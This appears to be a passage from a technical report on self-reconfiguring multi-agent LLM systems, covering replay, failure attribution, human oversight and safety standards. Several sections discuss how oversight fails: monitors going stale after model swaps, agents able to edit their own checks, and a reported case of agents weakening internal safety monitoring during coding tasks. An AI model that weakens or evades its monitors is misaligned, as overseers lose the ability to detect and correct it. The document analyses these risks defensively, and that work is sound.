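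Yang and colleagues compared EVOLVE with four other defences on three benchmarks, using four language models. EVOLVE came first in all 12 combinations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. Most of the gain came from analysing each new situation, and the growing library of tools contributed little. In one test, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.64 when EVOLVE had to use a fixed list of dangers, but only to 0.89 when it wrote its tools without reusing earlier ones.

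The audit found that the safety tools could themselves be unsafe. On average, more than 20 percent of tools newly written with DeepSeek and GPT-4o contained vulnerabilities. Auditing and repair reduced the share from 44.78 to 8.20 percent for DeepSeek's programming tools and from 15.89 to 1.87 percent for GPT-4o's finance tools. A language model judged which tools were vulnerable, so these figures omit any faults it missed.

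A safety check offers little protection if the system can rewrite it. Lin and colleagues warn that a check inside the changeable part of a system becomes another thing the system can optimise. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) therefore recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permission limits strictly outside that part. For the bug-report team, this means the fixer may propose a new test but must not be able to edit or delete the tests its own patches must pass.

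## Reproducing a run and finding the cause of a failure

Some harmful changes will get past every test, and then an engineer has to find out what happened. Suppose the bug-report team splits its fixer on Monday and releases a patch that charges some customers twice. On Tuesday, an engineer submits the same report again. This time the fixer's second patch passes, the orchestrator doesn't split the fixer, and the invoices are correct. The engineer knows that the team can handle the report, but not why it failed on Monday.

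"Reproducing" the failure could mean repeating Monday's run exactly, so that someone can inspect each step. It could also mean measuring how often the team fails on reports like this one, which takes many runs, not just a perfect recording of one, and those runs need not match. Or it could mean explaining Monday's failure by finding something that, if it had been different, would have led to a correct patch. Even an accurate failure rate would not provide that explanation for any particular failure.

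### Why identical requests lead to different runs

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. The probabilities can still differ slightly between runs because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a different result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one the model picks.

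Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show how a small difference between runs can lead to a different result. At temperature 0, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same programming task matched for 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search for" and looked in a single file, while the other continued "Let me check" and searched a whole directory. The run that looked in one file put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

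The three researchers tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. With DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, two runs typically first differed at the 5th token, and temperature 0 only delayed this to the 56th. It also cut the share of tasks solved from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. An engineer who chooses temperature 0 to make tests repeatable may therefore be testing a worse agent than the one customers use, and the results will still vary.

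Results on individual tasks can vary much more between runs than the total score does. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on 107 operations research tasks. The agent solved 47 of them at least once, but only 14 all three times.

Other sources of variation lie outside the model. Tools read databases and web pages that change. Agents that work in parallel may finish in a different order, which changes the order in which the next agent receives their messages. Model providers also add variation. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) names quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision) and load balancing as well as batching. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers either offer no control over the random seed or don't keep results the same when their infrastructure changes. A provider may even replace a model without changing its name.

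Researchers can remove much of this variation in a laboratory. *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock, fixed seeds, temperature 0 and exact model versions. With these settings, 25 of its 33 tasks gave nearly the same result every time. Most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks, mainly where agents had to act before something expired or stay within a limit on requests. A live service has no simulated clock, so its results will probably vary more.

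### How a small difference becomes a different team

Bjarnason and colleagues kept each scaffold fixed, so their figures don't cover systems that reconfigure themselves. If the bug-report team keeps its released configuration, two runs may differ in wording, but every patch goes from the fixer to the tester, and an engineer can compare the runs patch by patch. If the team can reconfigure itself and the second patch fails in only one run, that run continues with two specialists, and its later steps have no counterpart in the other run. In DyTopo, a slight rewording can change which agents receive a message.

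The effect on a measured quantity Y, such as the number of tokens used, follows from the law of total variance, where C is the configuration:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

The total variance is the average variance within each configuration plus the variance between the configurations' averages. Suppose the single fixer uses 40,000 tokens on average and the split team 90,000, each with a standard deviation of 5,000, and a fifth of runs split. In thousands of tokens, the variance is

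5² + 0.2 × 0.8 × 50² = 25 + 400 = 425

The standard deviation is about 20,600 tokens, four times the figure within either configuration. But the final result does not necessarily become less predictable. If the specialists succeed on reports where the single fixer would have failed, more runs will succeed, though in different ways.

### What a replayable record has to contain

Engineers who cannot reproduce a run can still replay a recording of it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves the input and output each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or decides where to send work next. In a full replay, each of these steps returns its saved output, so the run repeats without calling the model. Engineers can also run chosen steps live with new code. In one test incident, an agent received a request to sell about $1,000 of stock and sold 1,000 shares, worth about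 $190,000. Replaying that order to a tool with a new limit on order value shows whether the limit would have stopped it.

Chronicle gave the right verdict on all six test incidents, but each incident had only three steps and used a fixed program instead of a language model. Saving a step took 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes. A real agent's long prompts would take more space, but recording would still use few resources compared with running the model.

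Chronicle stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording. This is sensible when new code leads the orchestrator to form a different team, because the saved outputs came from the old one. However, Chronicle does not detect when the same steps occur in a different order, and it does not capture parallel tool calls, although both are common in teams of agents.

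Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a recorder for such teams, called SymTrace. It stores a run as

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

where T is the task, s₀ the starting state, c the configuration, G a graph of which events depended on which, O the order in which they happened, and R the inputs and outputs of the model and tool calls.

This format has one configuration for the whole run. That is enough if every later change follows from the saved outputs, because a restarted orchestrator will receive the same two failed test results and split the fixer again. But a replay can miss a change if its trigger depends on anything else. ATM decides when to split an agent partly from the length of its queue and the time it spends waiting. During a replay, saved answers return almost at once, so no queue forms and the agent may never split. A system that reconfigures itself therefore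 needs a log entry for each change as well as the record of ordinary steps.

| What to record | In Monday's run |
|---|---|
| Both configurations, each with a version | Models, instructions, tools, code and links before and after the split |
| Trigger values | Two failed patches, and the rule that two are enough |
| Proposal | The orchestrator's full plan for the specialists, and any plans it rejected |
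| Decision | The checks that the plan passed, and who or what approved it |
| State moved | The reader's description, and a note that the fixer's own notes were left behind |
| Model and tool outputs | Every reply, test result and invoice record, with the request that produced it |
| Order of events | Which specialist's patch reached the tester first |

An engineer can identify a version by its hash, a short string that is computed from the version's contents and changes if they change. For a rented model, the engineer can record only the name and version the provider gives, so the log would not show an update that left both the same.

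### What replay can and cannot answer

Luan and colleagues ran three existing multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks, collected 536 failures and tried to reproduce each one at temperature 0. Restarting the task from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68.0 percent of the time, and only 41.4 percent of the failures recurred in all three attempts. Replaying the saved steps up to a chosen point and continuing live from there raised these figures to 80.8 and 52.4 percent.

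They also compared ways of repairing the failures. Complete reruns, including some that gave the agents criticism of their earlier answer, repaired at most 6.9 percent of the failures within three attempts. Replaying a run exactly up to a suspicious step and then making one change there repaired about 20 percent. The steps after the change still ran live, so luck may account for some of these repairs too. But the exact replay rules out a difference in an earlier step, which is what happened on Tuesday with the bug-report team.

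An engineer may also want to know what would have happened on Monday if the orchestrator had kept the single fixer. The recording doesn't show this, because the fixer never wrote a third patch. The engineer can restore the files and notes as they were after the second failure, then continue live many times with the split and many times without it. Suppose 14 of 20 runs succeed with the split and 9 of 20 without. The difference is 25 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +55, so even 40 extra runs would not settle whether the split helped on this one report.

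### Finding the decisive step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates a step by considering how the run would have unfolded if the agent had acted correctly at that point, and notes that several steps can qualify as responsible. On Monday, either passing the fixer's notes to the specialists or using a stricter test might have prevented the double charges.

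Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attribute a failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable. If a checker misses an error it was responsible for catching, they attribute the failure to the checker. Under this rule, the tester would be at fault for the double charges. The rule gives a single answer, but engineers who always followed it might never repair the handover between the fixer and the specialists.

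People also disagree about what caused a failure. In Luan and colleagues' data, all three annotators chose the same step for 74 percent of the failures. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models generally identify the cause with less than 10 percent accuracy. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that such poor results are due in large part to benchmarks that accept only one cause when several are reasonable.

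The accuracy of a diagnosis also depends on what the record contains. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failures from three agent systems and had a language-model agent search each trace for the cause. They then removed parts of the record.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without task and configuration details | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
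| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The configuration details list the agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's design. In tests where the method was also given the correct answer to the task, letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised its step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. Without that answer, step accuracy on the full record was 26.1 percent.

One of the three systems, Captain-Agent, assembles a new team for each task. The method found the right step in 30.6 percent of Captain-Agent's failures and 30.8 percent of those of Magentic-One, which has fixed roles. A changing team therefore need not be harder to diagnose if the record includes its configuration. But Captain-Agent's decisive errors were spread over the whole run, while the two fixed systems made theirs mostly in the early steps, so someone who read only the beginning of a trace would miss more of Captain-Agent's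 errors.

Planting a fault in a run avoids disputes over what caused the failure, because the cause is known. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then introducing a fault. These planted faults may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own.

A reconfiguration can cause a failure, but the usual definition of failure attribution fits this case poorly. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines attribution as a function that takes one system configuration, the user's request and the trace, and returns an agent and a step. Monday's run had more than one configuration. If ordinary code had split the fixer after counting two failures, there would also be no agent for the function to return.

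### Whether knowing the team's structure helps

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model diagnoses failures better when it is given the agents' coordination pattern. They used 851 traces from three frameworks, with labels for 14 kinds of failure. In one trace, a reviewer asks for support for interrupted file transfers. The tester instead adds tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepts them. The agents shared a message pool, so the tester could read the reviewer's request. A model given this information can check whether the tester acted on the request.

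Liu and colleagues gave the judging model the pattern's name, a short description of its typical problems, and the frequency of each kind of failure with that pattern in a separate set of 400 traces. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the 14 kinds of failure so that rare kinds count as much as common ones.

| Traces | Judging model | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
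|---|---|---|---|
| 851 ordinary traces | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| 851 ordinary traces | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| 961 traces with planted faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| 961 traces with planted faults | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The weaker model's score doubled on the ordinary traces. It scored nearly as high, 0.346, when software inferred the pattern from the messages. The software identified the pattern correctly in 93.8 percent of these traces, and in 76.5 percent of 408 traces where a single framework ran all four patterns.

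Some of the gain may come from recognising the framework. Each framework in the ordinary traces used only one pattern, so the failure frequencies could reflect MetaGPT itself, for example, as much as the shared message pool it uses. On the planted faults, which cover other frameworks and patterns, gpt-mini's gain shrank from 0.177 to 0.017, which fits this explanation. But gpt-5.4 gained slightly more on the planted faults than on the ordinary traces, and the types of fault also differed. Knowing the pattern probably helps, but the best score was only 0.399.

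The method also saves money by inferring the pattern once and reusing it for later runs, which works only if the pattern stays the same. A team that changes from a star to a chain halfway through a run fits neither label. With a configuration log, engineers could look up the pattern in use at each step and diagnose each part of the run separately, but the study did not test this.

### Which links affected the answer

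A pattern's name does not show which of its links mattered. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, published in August, tested this by removing one link at a time while keeping the agents, their prompts and the other links. The effect of link e in a team with graph G is

Δₑ = Q(G) − Q(G without e)

where Q is the average score over five runs. They also measured whether the final answers became more varied without the link, and combined the two results with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A small network trained on these scores then predicted which links and agents a new team could do without.

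Five runs give a noisy estimate. If the team answers a question correctly half the time and a link has no effect, the intact team still has a 38% chance of scoring higher than the team without it. Training on many links should average out some of this noise, but the score for one link on one question is weak evidence of that link's effect.

On teams designed by G-Designer, removing the lowest-ranked three quarters of the links changed average accuracy on six benchmarks only from 89.6 to 90.1 percent, so most of those links apparently made little difference to the answers. Removing links at random usually lowered accuracy on the two benchmarks where Li and colleagues tried it, which suggests that the choice of links mattered. Removing a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents reduced token use by 20 to 26 percent across four team-design methods. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points, which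 could be chance, since two of the benchmarks had only 124 and 153 questions.

The method has two weaknesses for explaining failures. First, it replaces every negative effect on the score with zero, because its purpose is to find links that support good answers. A link that carried a misleading message would have a negative effect, so the method would hide a link that an engineer investigating Monday's patch would want to see. Second, it removes only one link at a time. If two links carry the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem useless even if the team fails when both are removed.

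Testing every step or link by rerunning the team takes many runs, so it helps to know which ones to test first. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) presents a method that predicts from a trace which events a replay would show to be important. On kinds of trace absent from the training data, the method's five highest-ranked events had a recall of 0.93. The paper leaves replays that vary by chance to future work.

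### Reporting results

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and reporting the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and the share solved in all k. With k = 5, DeepSWE-preview in its own training scaffold had an average success rate of 34.4 percent, solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once, and solved 15.5 percent in all five attempts. The share solved at least once matters little to a company whose customers submit each bug report only once.

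For a system that reconfigures itself, a report should also list the configurations that occurred and the failures in each. If the company ran 50 bug reports four times each, its results might look like this:

| Configurations in the run | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Single fixer throughout | 170 | 5 (2.9%) |
| One split | 26 | 6 (23%) |
| A split and a further change | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| All runs | 200 | 13 (6.5%) |

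The overall rate of 6.5 percent depends on how many reports trigger a split. The rates in different rows are not directly comparable, because split teams get the harder reports. Four runs are also too few to judge the teams that changed twice. The company should give the model versions and the dates of the runs. It should also count how many of the 50 reports led to a split in some of their four runs but not in others, which would directly measure how often chance alone changes the team.

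## What human overseers can know and control

A person who is supposed to prevent failures like Monday's double charges has to work while the configuration is still changing, whereas an engineer who investigates them afterwards has a finished record and can spend days on it. The overseer needs to know which configuration is running, what changed and why, and what the system may do next, all early enough to act. For example, the person on duty might notice a strange patch and tell the system to pause the fixer. If the orchestrator split the fixer into two specialists a minute earlier, the command goes to an agent that no longer exists, and the specialists carry on editing.

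### Mode awareness in the cockpit

Pilots had trouble keeping track of how their automated systems were configured long before AI agents existed. An airliner's flight management system can fly the aircraft from takeoff to landing, and it has many modes, which are settings that determine how it flies and responds to the pilots. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes it as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a system that responds differently to the same input in different configurations.

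Early automation changed mode only when an operator told it to. Later systems also change mode by themselves, for example when an aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when a pilot is about to put it into an unsafe state. The aircraft may therefore be in a mode the pilot doesn't expect even if the pilot has done nothing, and the pilot's error may be failing to intervene. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, use the term "mode awareness" for a supervisor's ability to follow and anticipate what automated systems do.

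An air crash at Bangalore in 1990 illustrates the danger. A pilot can start a mode called open descent by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling a knob. But selecting a lower altitude starts open descent without the knob if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. The pilot apparently did this without realising how close the aircraft was to its target. In open descent the engines idle, and the system maintains speed by descending, ignoring any programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered the mode 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

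Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots on several awkward events in a simulator. During an aborted takeoff, 65 percent of them did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling engine power. Some of these pilots could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in time. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. The researchers chose events that would test mode awareness, so the figures do not show how often pilots lose track of the active mode on an ordinary flight. But they suggest that an overseer who can explain the bug-report team's design in a meeting may still miss a split during a busy shift.

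*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to operators misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and having difficulty predicting what the system will do. Agents make the last two problems worse because operators can't study a team in advance if the orchestrator creates it at run time, whereas pilots can study an airliner's fixed list of modes before a flight.

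Several of Sarter and Woods' remedies also apply to agents. They recommend fewer and simpler modes, training in which people practise mode changes in realistic situations, and displays of past and predicted behaviour. They also suggest signalling changes by sound or touch when people's eyes are busy. Predicting behaviour means accounting for future events, which is hard in general but easy for some triggers. For example, the bug-report team's screen could display a warning that one more failed patch will split the fixer.

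### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. On 15 November 1967, one broke up over California and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, one that adjusts its own settings in flight. The aircraft's system, the MH-96, set how strongly the control surfaces responded to commands.

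In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct an X-15 flight from the moment it left its carrier aircraft at 10:30:07. The X-15's main orientation instrument had two modes, a normal one and a precision one that pilots used only occasionally.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | A motor in an experiment causes electrical interference |
| 10:31:34 | Adams switches the instrument to precision mode while two malfunction lights are on |
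| 10:33:05 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is in "real good shape" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into a steep inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

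Adams had changed the instrument's mode himself, but the evidence suggests that after taking direct control he reacted to the instrument as if it were in normal mode. He also seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation, which broke up the aircraft just after it had recovered from a spin. They list the MH-96's design as a contributing factor because it allowed a failure in that system to interfere with his control of the aircraft.

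Accounts of the causes differ. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board blamed distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the design of the aircraft, on ground control, and on managers who had not required environmental tests of the experimental equipment. They find no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the powered climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

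The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, so its staff did not know the aircraft was turning sideways. NASA added one after the accident. But Barshi and colleagues point out that the staff had other warnings. Data from the aircraft became erratic a minute after launch, Adams reported the malfunction lights, and one controller noticed that Adams was having trouble with the controls. Barshi and colleagues think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission at that point.

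In the accident, Adams took over part of the control by hand while an adaptive part of the MH-96 stayed active. An overseer who pauses one agent is in a similar position if the orchestrator can create another in response. A stop command should therefore halt the component that makes changes as well as the agents that do the work.

### New configurations behind old names and old monitors

Some reconfigurations are designed to be hard to see. ATM's coordinator keeps the old agent's name and address, so other agents get uninterrupted service, and Sidik and colleagues describe the restructuring as invisible to those agents. But a monitoring screen that lists agents by name would show the same entry before and after the change, even though the name now refers to a coordinator and two specialists.

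Engineers can attach a configuration version to every reply, which reveals a change in the system even when its address stays the same. Callers can ignore the version, while monitoring software raises an alert when it changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends modelling failures together with the model version, tools, memory policy and topology in use, so engineers can compare performance before and after a correction.

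The software that monitors an AI system for bad behaviour can also fall out of date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model a typical AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. The study applies three methods from safety engineering. One of them, which looks for harm that can arise from ordinary variation even when no part fails, identified a problem the paper calls model swap discontinuity. When the company replaces an agent's model, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitor still compares it with what was normal for the old model.

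Suppose a monitor gives each session a suspicion score and raises an alert if the score is above 2. With the old model, harmless sessions score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The new model might write shorter commands that look less suspicious, which would lower every score by 1, or wordier ones that would raise every score by 1.

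| Model | Harmful sessions flagged | False alarms per 1,000 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 84% | 23 |
| New model, scores 1 lower | 50% | 1 |
| New model, scores 1 higher | 98% | 159 |

The second row is the most dangerous because alerts nearly stop and the staff may conclude that the new model behaves better, when the monitor now misses half of the harmful sessions. The company would find this out if it tested the monitor on deliberately harmful sessions from the new model before the swap. A split or a new tool could shift the scores in the same way, since it also changes what normal work looks like.

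Carlucci and colleagues had no access to companies' internal data and say they have not confirmed that these problems occur in practice. But the problems could occur whenever a new model runs under a monitor that nobody has updated. A change can also affect the monitoring itself. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring system during coding tasks.

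### What each form of control costs

People can control reconfiguration before, during or after a change, and each method leaves a different gap.

| Form of control | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | Reviewers' time, and delays while the system waits | Harm from several changes that each look acceptable |
| Approve a range in advance | Work to define the range and keep it current | Harmful combinations within the range |
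| Freeze some parts | Faults in those parts last until a person repairs them | Changes elsewhere that make a frozen part unsuitable |
| Limit the rate of change | Slower repairs | A single harmful change |
| Review afterwards | Cleaning up after bad changes | Harm that happens before the review or that nobody can undo |

Approving every change soon becomes unmanageable. If a system makes 200 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take about 17 hours. One person with six hours could review 72 changes, leaving 128 more in the queue every day, or could spend less than two minutes on each. Delay is most harmful for changes made during a run, because the orchestrator splits the fixer to help with a bug report that is already open. Engineers of conventional adaptive software have run into the same limit. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on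 Self-Adaptation* (2022) reports that practitioners want people to supervise adaptation without being constantly involved, so that they do not become a bottleneck.

Even with a full five minutes, a reviewer may not form an independent judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that reviewers will read an agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and then confirm what the agent intended instead of evaluating the code themselves. They think this can happen even to careful reviewers who are not in a hurry. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who said they found it hard to review code written by agents. One of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. The company could at least show reviewers the difference between the old and new configurations first, and show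 them the orchestrator's reasons only after they have recorded their own view.

Approving a range in advance saves much of this time. If 180 of the 200 changes are splits that follow a tested template, a person needs to review only the other 20, which takes an hour and 40 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues assume a similar arrangement in their model company, where agents may run commands from an approved list and usually need a person's approval for others. They found public descriptions of such lists, but not of who writes and maintains them. Someone inside a company may well have that job, but if nobody does, exceptions can accumulate, each for a good reason, until the list permits far more than anyone intended. Reviewing each new change will not reveal this, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of the exceptions.

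Freezing suits the parts that no agent should need to change, such as permissions and monitoring. After the incidents it disclosed in October, OpenAI updated its automated code review to block attempts to turn off safety monitoring, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring*. But a monitor that stays the same falls out of date as the models around it change, so someone on the staff has to keep it current, and agents should have no way to edit it.

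Limiting how often a system can reconfigure itself can give people time to respond. Suppose the monitor reports a bad change after 30 minutes and the person on duty takes another 15 to understand it and stop the system. If the system changes its configuration every ten minutes, four more changes take effect in the meantime, and each may depend on the bad one. With a limit of one change an hour, no more take effect before the person stops the system. ATM's waiting periods do not provide this time because they apply only after it rejects a proposal. Accepted changes could therefore follow one another without a pause.

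Review afterwards is the easiest method to apply to every change, but it often comes late. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic, and its reviews arrive about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. An agent that calls a tool every ten seconds makes 180 calls in that time. At Anthropic, automated filters come first and people read roughly thirty summaries a week. A warning may therefore arrive after the company has merged the agent's code.

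People can also miss harmful changes by reviewing only a sample. If one of 200 changes is harmful and a person reviews 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 10 percent. If ten are harmful, the chance of finding at least one is about 66 percent. Sampling is more useful for finding a recurring problem than for catching a single harmful change.

A late review can still limit the damage if someone can act on it quickly. Carlucci and colleagues examine stop commands that come too late, either because the signal is slow to reach the person responsible or because that person has to wait for a decision. They also found that someone is identified in the published record as able to expand a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody is identified as able to reduce it. A company should decide who may stop the system before a stop is needed, and should time a rehearsal of the stop.

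OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had not covered. The company paused access, then added new tests, monitoring of whole runs, and more visibility and control for users before restoring limited access. Limiting use at the start also meant that fewer people could run into the failures.

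Operators can restore an earlier configuration only if the recovery mechanism works. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one operator's experience on one platform. Trials before release worked well for behaviour the operator could see, but the clearest failures were in less visible areas, including backups, automated recovery and the completeness of monitoring. Additional automated reviewers and monitors were useful, but the operator could not assume their reports were correct.

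The company could sensibly combine several of these controls for the bug-report team. It could freeze permissions and tests, let the orchestrator use approved templates for temporary splits, and require a person's approval before any new tool goes into the shared folder. The script would wait for review while the split went ahead. A daily limit on persistent changes would keep the reviewer's workload manageable, and the company could check a random sample of the splits to see whether the templates still suited the work.

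### Whether explanations help people judge

Better displays can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) first found that people missed small but important errors in an agent system's long record of its work. In a second study, people could rely too much on a result if the overall process looked reasonable. The researchers then built a new interface and compared people's judgements with and without it. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that judged such a tool by asking its users would probably overrate it.

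Other studies are more encouraging, though they measure less. DiLLS summarises the behaviour of a team of agents at three levels of detail, and *Within the MDT Room* (2026) reports that it significantly improved developers' ability to locate and understand failures. However, *DiLLS* (2026) acknowledges that its study had no agreed right answers to check the diagnoses against and did not test whether the participants' proposed repairs worked. The researchers asked participants for evidence instead, which is reasonable, but a wrong diagnosis can still seem convincing. *XAgen* (2025) compared a flowchart of an agent team's work with raw logs and an existing monitoring tool. Its eight participants, all from the researchers' own organisation, said the flowchart made the workflow easier to understand.

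Understanding a run is also of limited use to someone who cannot change it. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* distinguishes transparency, which helps people understand a system's actions and intentions, from collaboration, in which they correct its errors. Many tools offer only transparency. *AgentGUI* (2026) lists several that display an agent's work as graphs or statistics but don't let people redirect it. It also lists others, such as AGDebugger, that let people edit messages and reset a team of agents.

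Overseers can easily ask agents why they reconfigured, but the answers may be unreliable. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made decisions in pairs and judged how responsibility was divided. These judgements were largely unrelated to how much the agents compromised, and the paper cautions against oversight that relies on such reports. The agents were not explaining a reconfiguration, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the reliability of those explanations.

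The orchestrator's code can supply a more dependable explanation when it applied a written rule. For the invoice report, it could produce a note like this one from the log:

- Now running: two specialists instead of one fixer
- Reason: two patches failed, and the rule requires a split after two
- Next: the single fixer returns when a patch passes
- Time to intervene: no patch reaches customers before the tester accepts it

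Such a note is harder to write when the system learned for itself when to adapt, because there may be no written rule to quote. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) addresses this case. The same difficulty arises when a language model chooses specialists. The note could report which plan the orchestrator chose and which checks the plan passed, but overseers would still need independent evidence for the model's stated reasons.

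A good test of these notes would resemble Sarter and Woods' simulator study. Engineers would watch a team that sometimes reorganised itself, with harmful changes planted among harmless ones, and only half of the engineers would receive the notes. The test should measure how many harmful changes each group stopped in time and how many harmless ones it stopped by mistake.

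## How safety standards and laws treat systems that change in use

A safety approval covers the version of a system that somebody assessed, so it is useful only if that version is in use. Assessors normally check this directly. If a product contains a ready-made software component with its own safety certificate, they compare the configuration on the certificate with the one in the product, according to The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023). A system that reconfigures itself could pass this check and fail it a few hours later.

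Standards bodies and lawmakers have responded in four ways. They discourage change during operation, freeze what a system has learned before it enters service, approve a range of changes in advance, or require a new assessment after a large change.

To compare them, suppose a hospital uses a version of the bug-report team to correct doses in patients' medication records. The reader describes a reported error, the fixer corrects the record, and the tester checks the correction against the hospital's rules. After two failed corrections, the orchestrator splits the fixer into two specialists, one for prescriptions and one for laboratory results. One specialist writes a script that recalculates doses from patients' weights and saves it for later use.

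### Discouraging change during operation

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor when its pressure gets too high. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only when needed, the permitted probability of failure ranges from 1 in 10 at the lenient end of SIL 1 to 1 in 100,000 at the strict end of SIL 4.

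Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, rates design techniques at each level in Table A.2, including "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration". Published accounts of the AI entry disagree. Lundteigen (2026) writes in the university course text *Functional Safety* that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the 2010 edition is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it above that level. *AI at work* (2021) also describes the SIL 1 rating as neutral.

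*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) lists both techniques as "NR", or not recommended, at SIL 2 to 4. Its clause numbers for the two entries differ from those in the 2010 edition, so the ratings may come from an older edition. The 2010 table still includes dynamic reconfiguration.

"Not recommended" (NR) is weaker than "not permitted". The 61508 Association's guide explains that, where the standard uses the label for the independence of assessors, anyone who chooses an NR option should give a detailed rationale. Lundteigen's account is therefore too strong as a reading of the table, but it may describe practice well. She points out that the standard expects safety software to be simple, understandable and predictable, which AI systems can rarely be shown to be.

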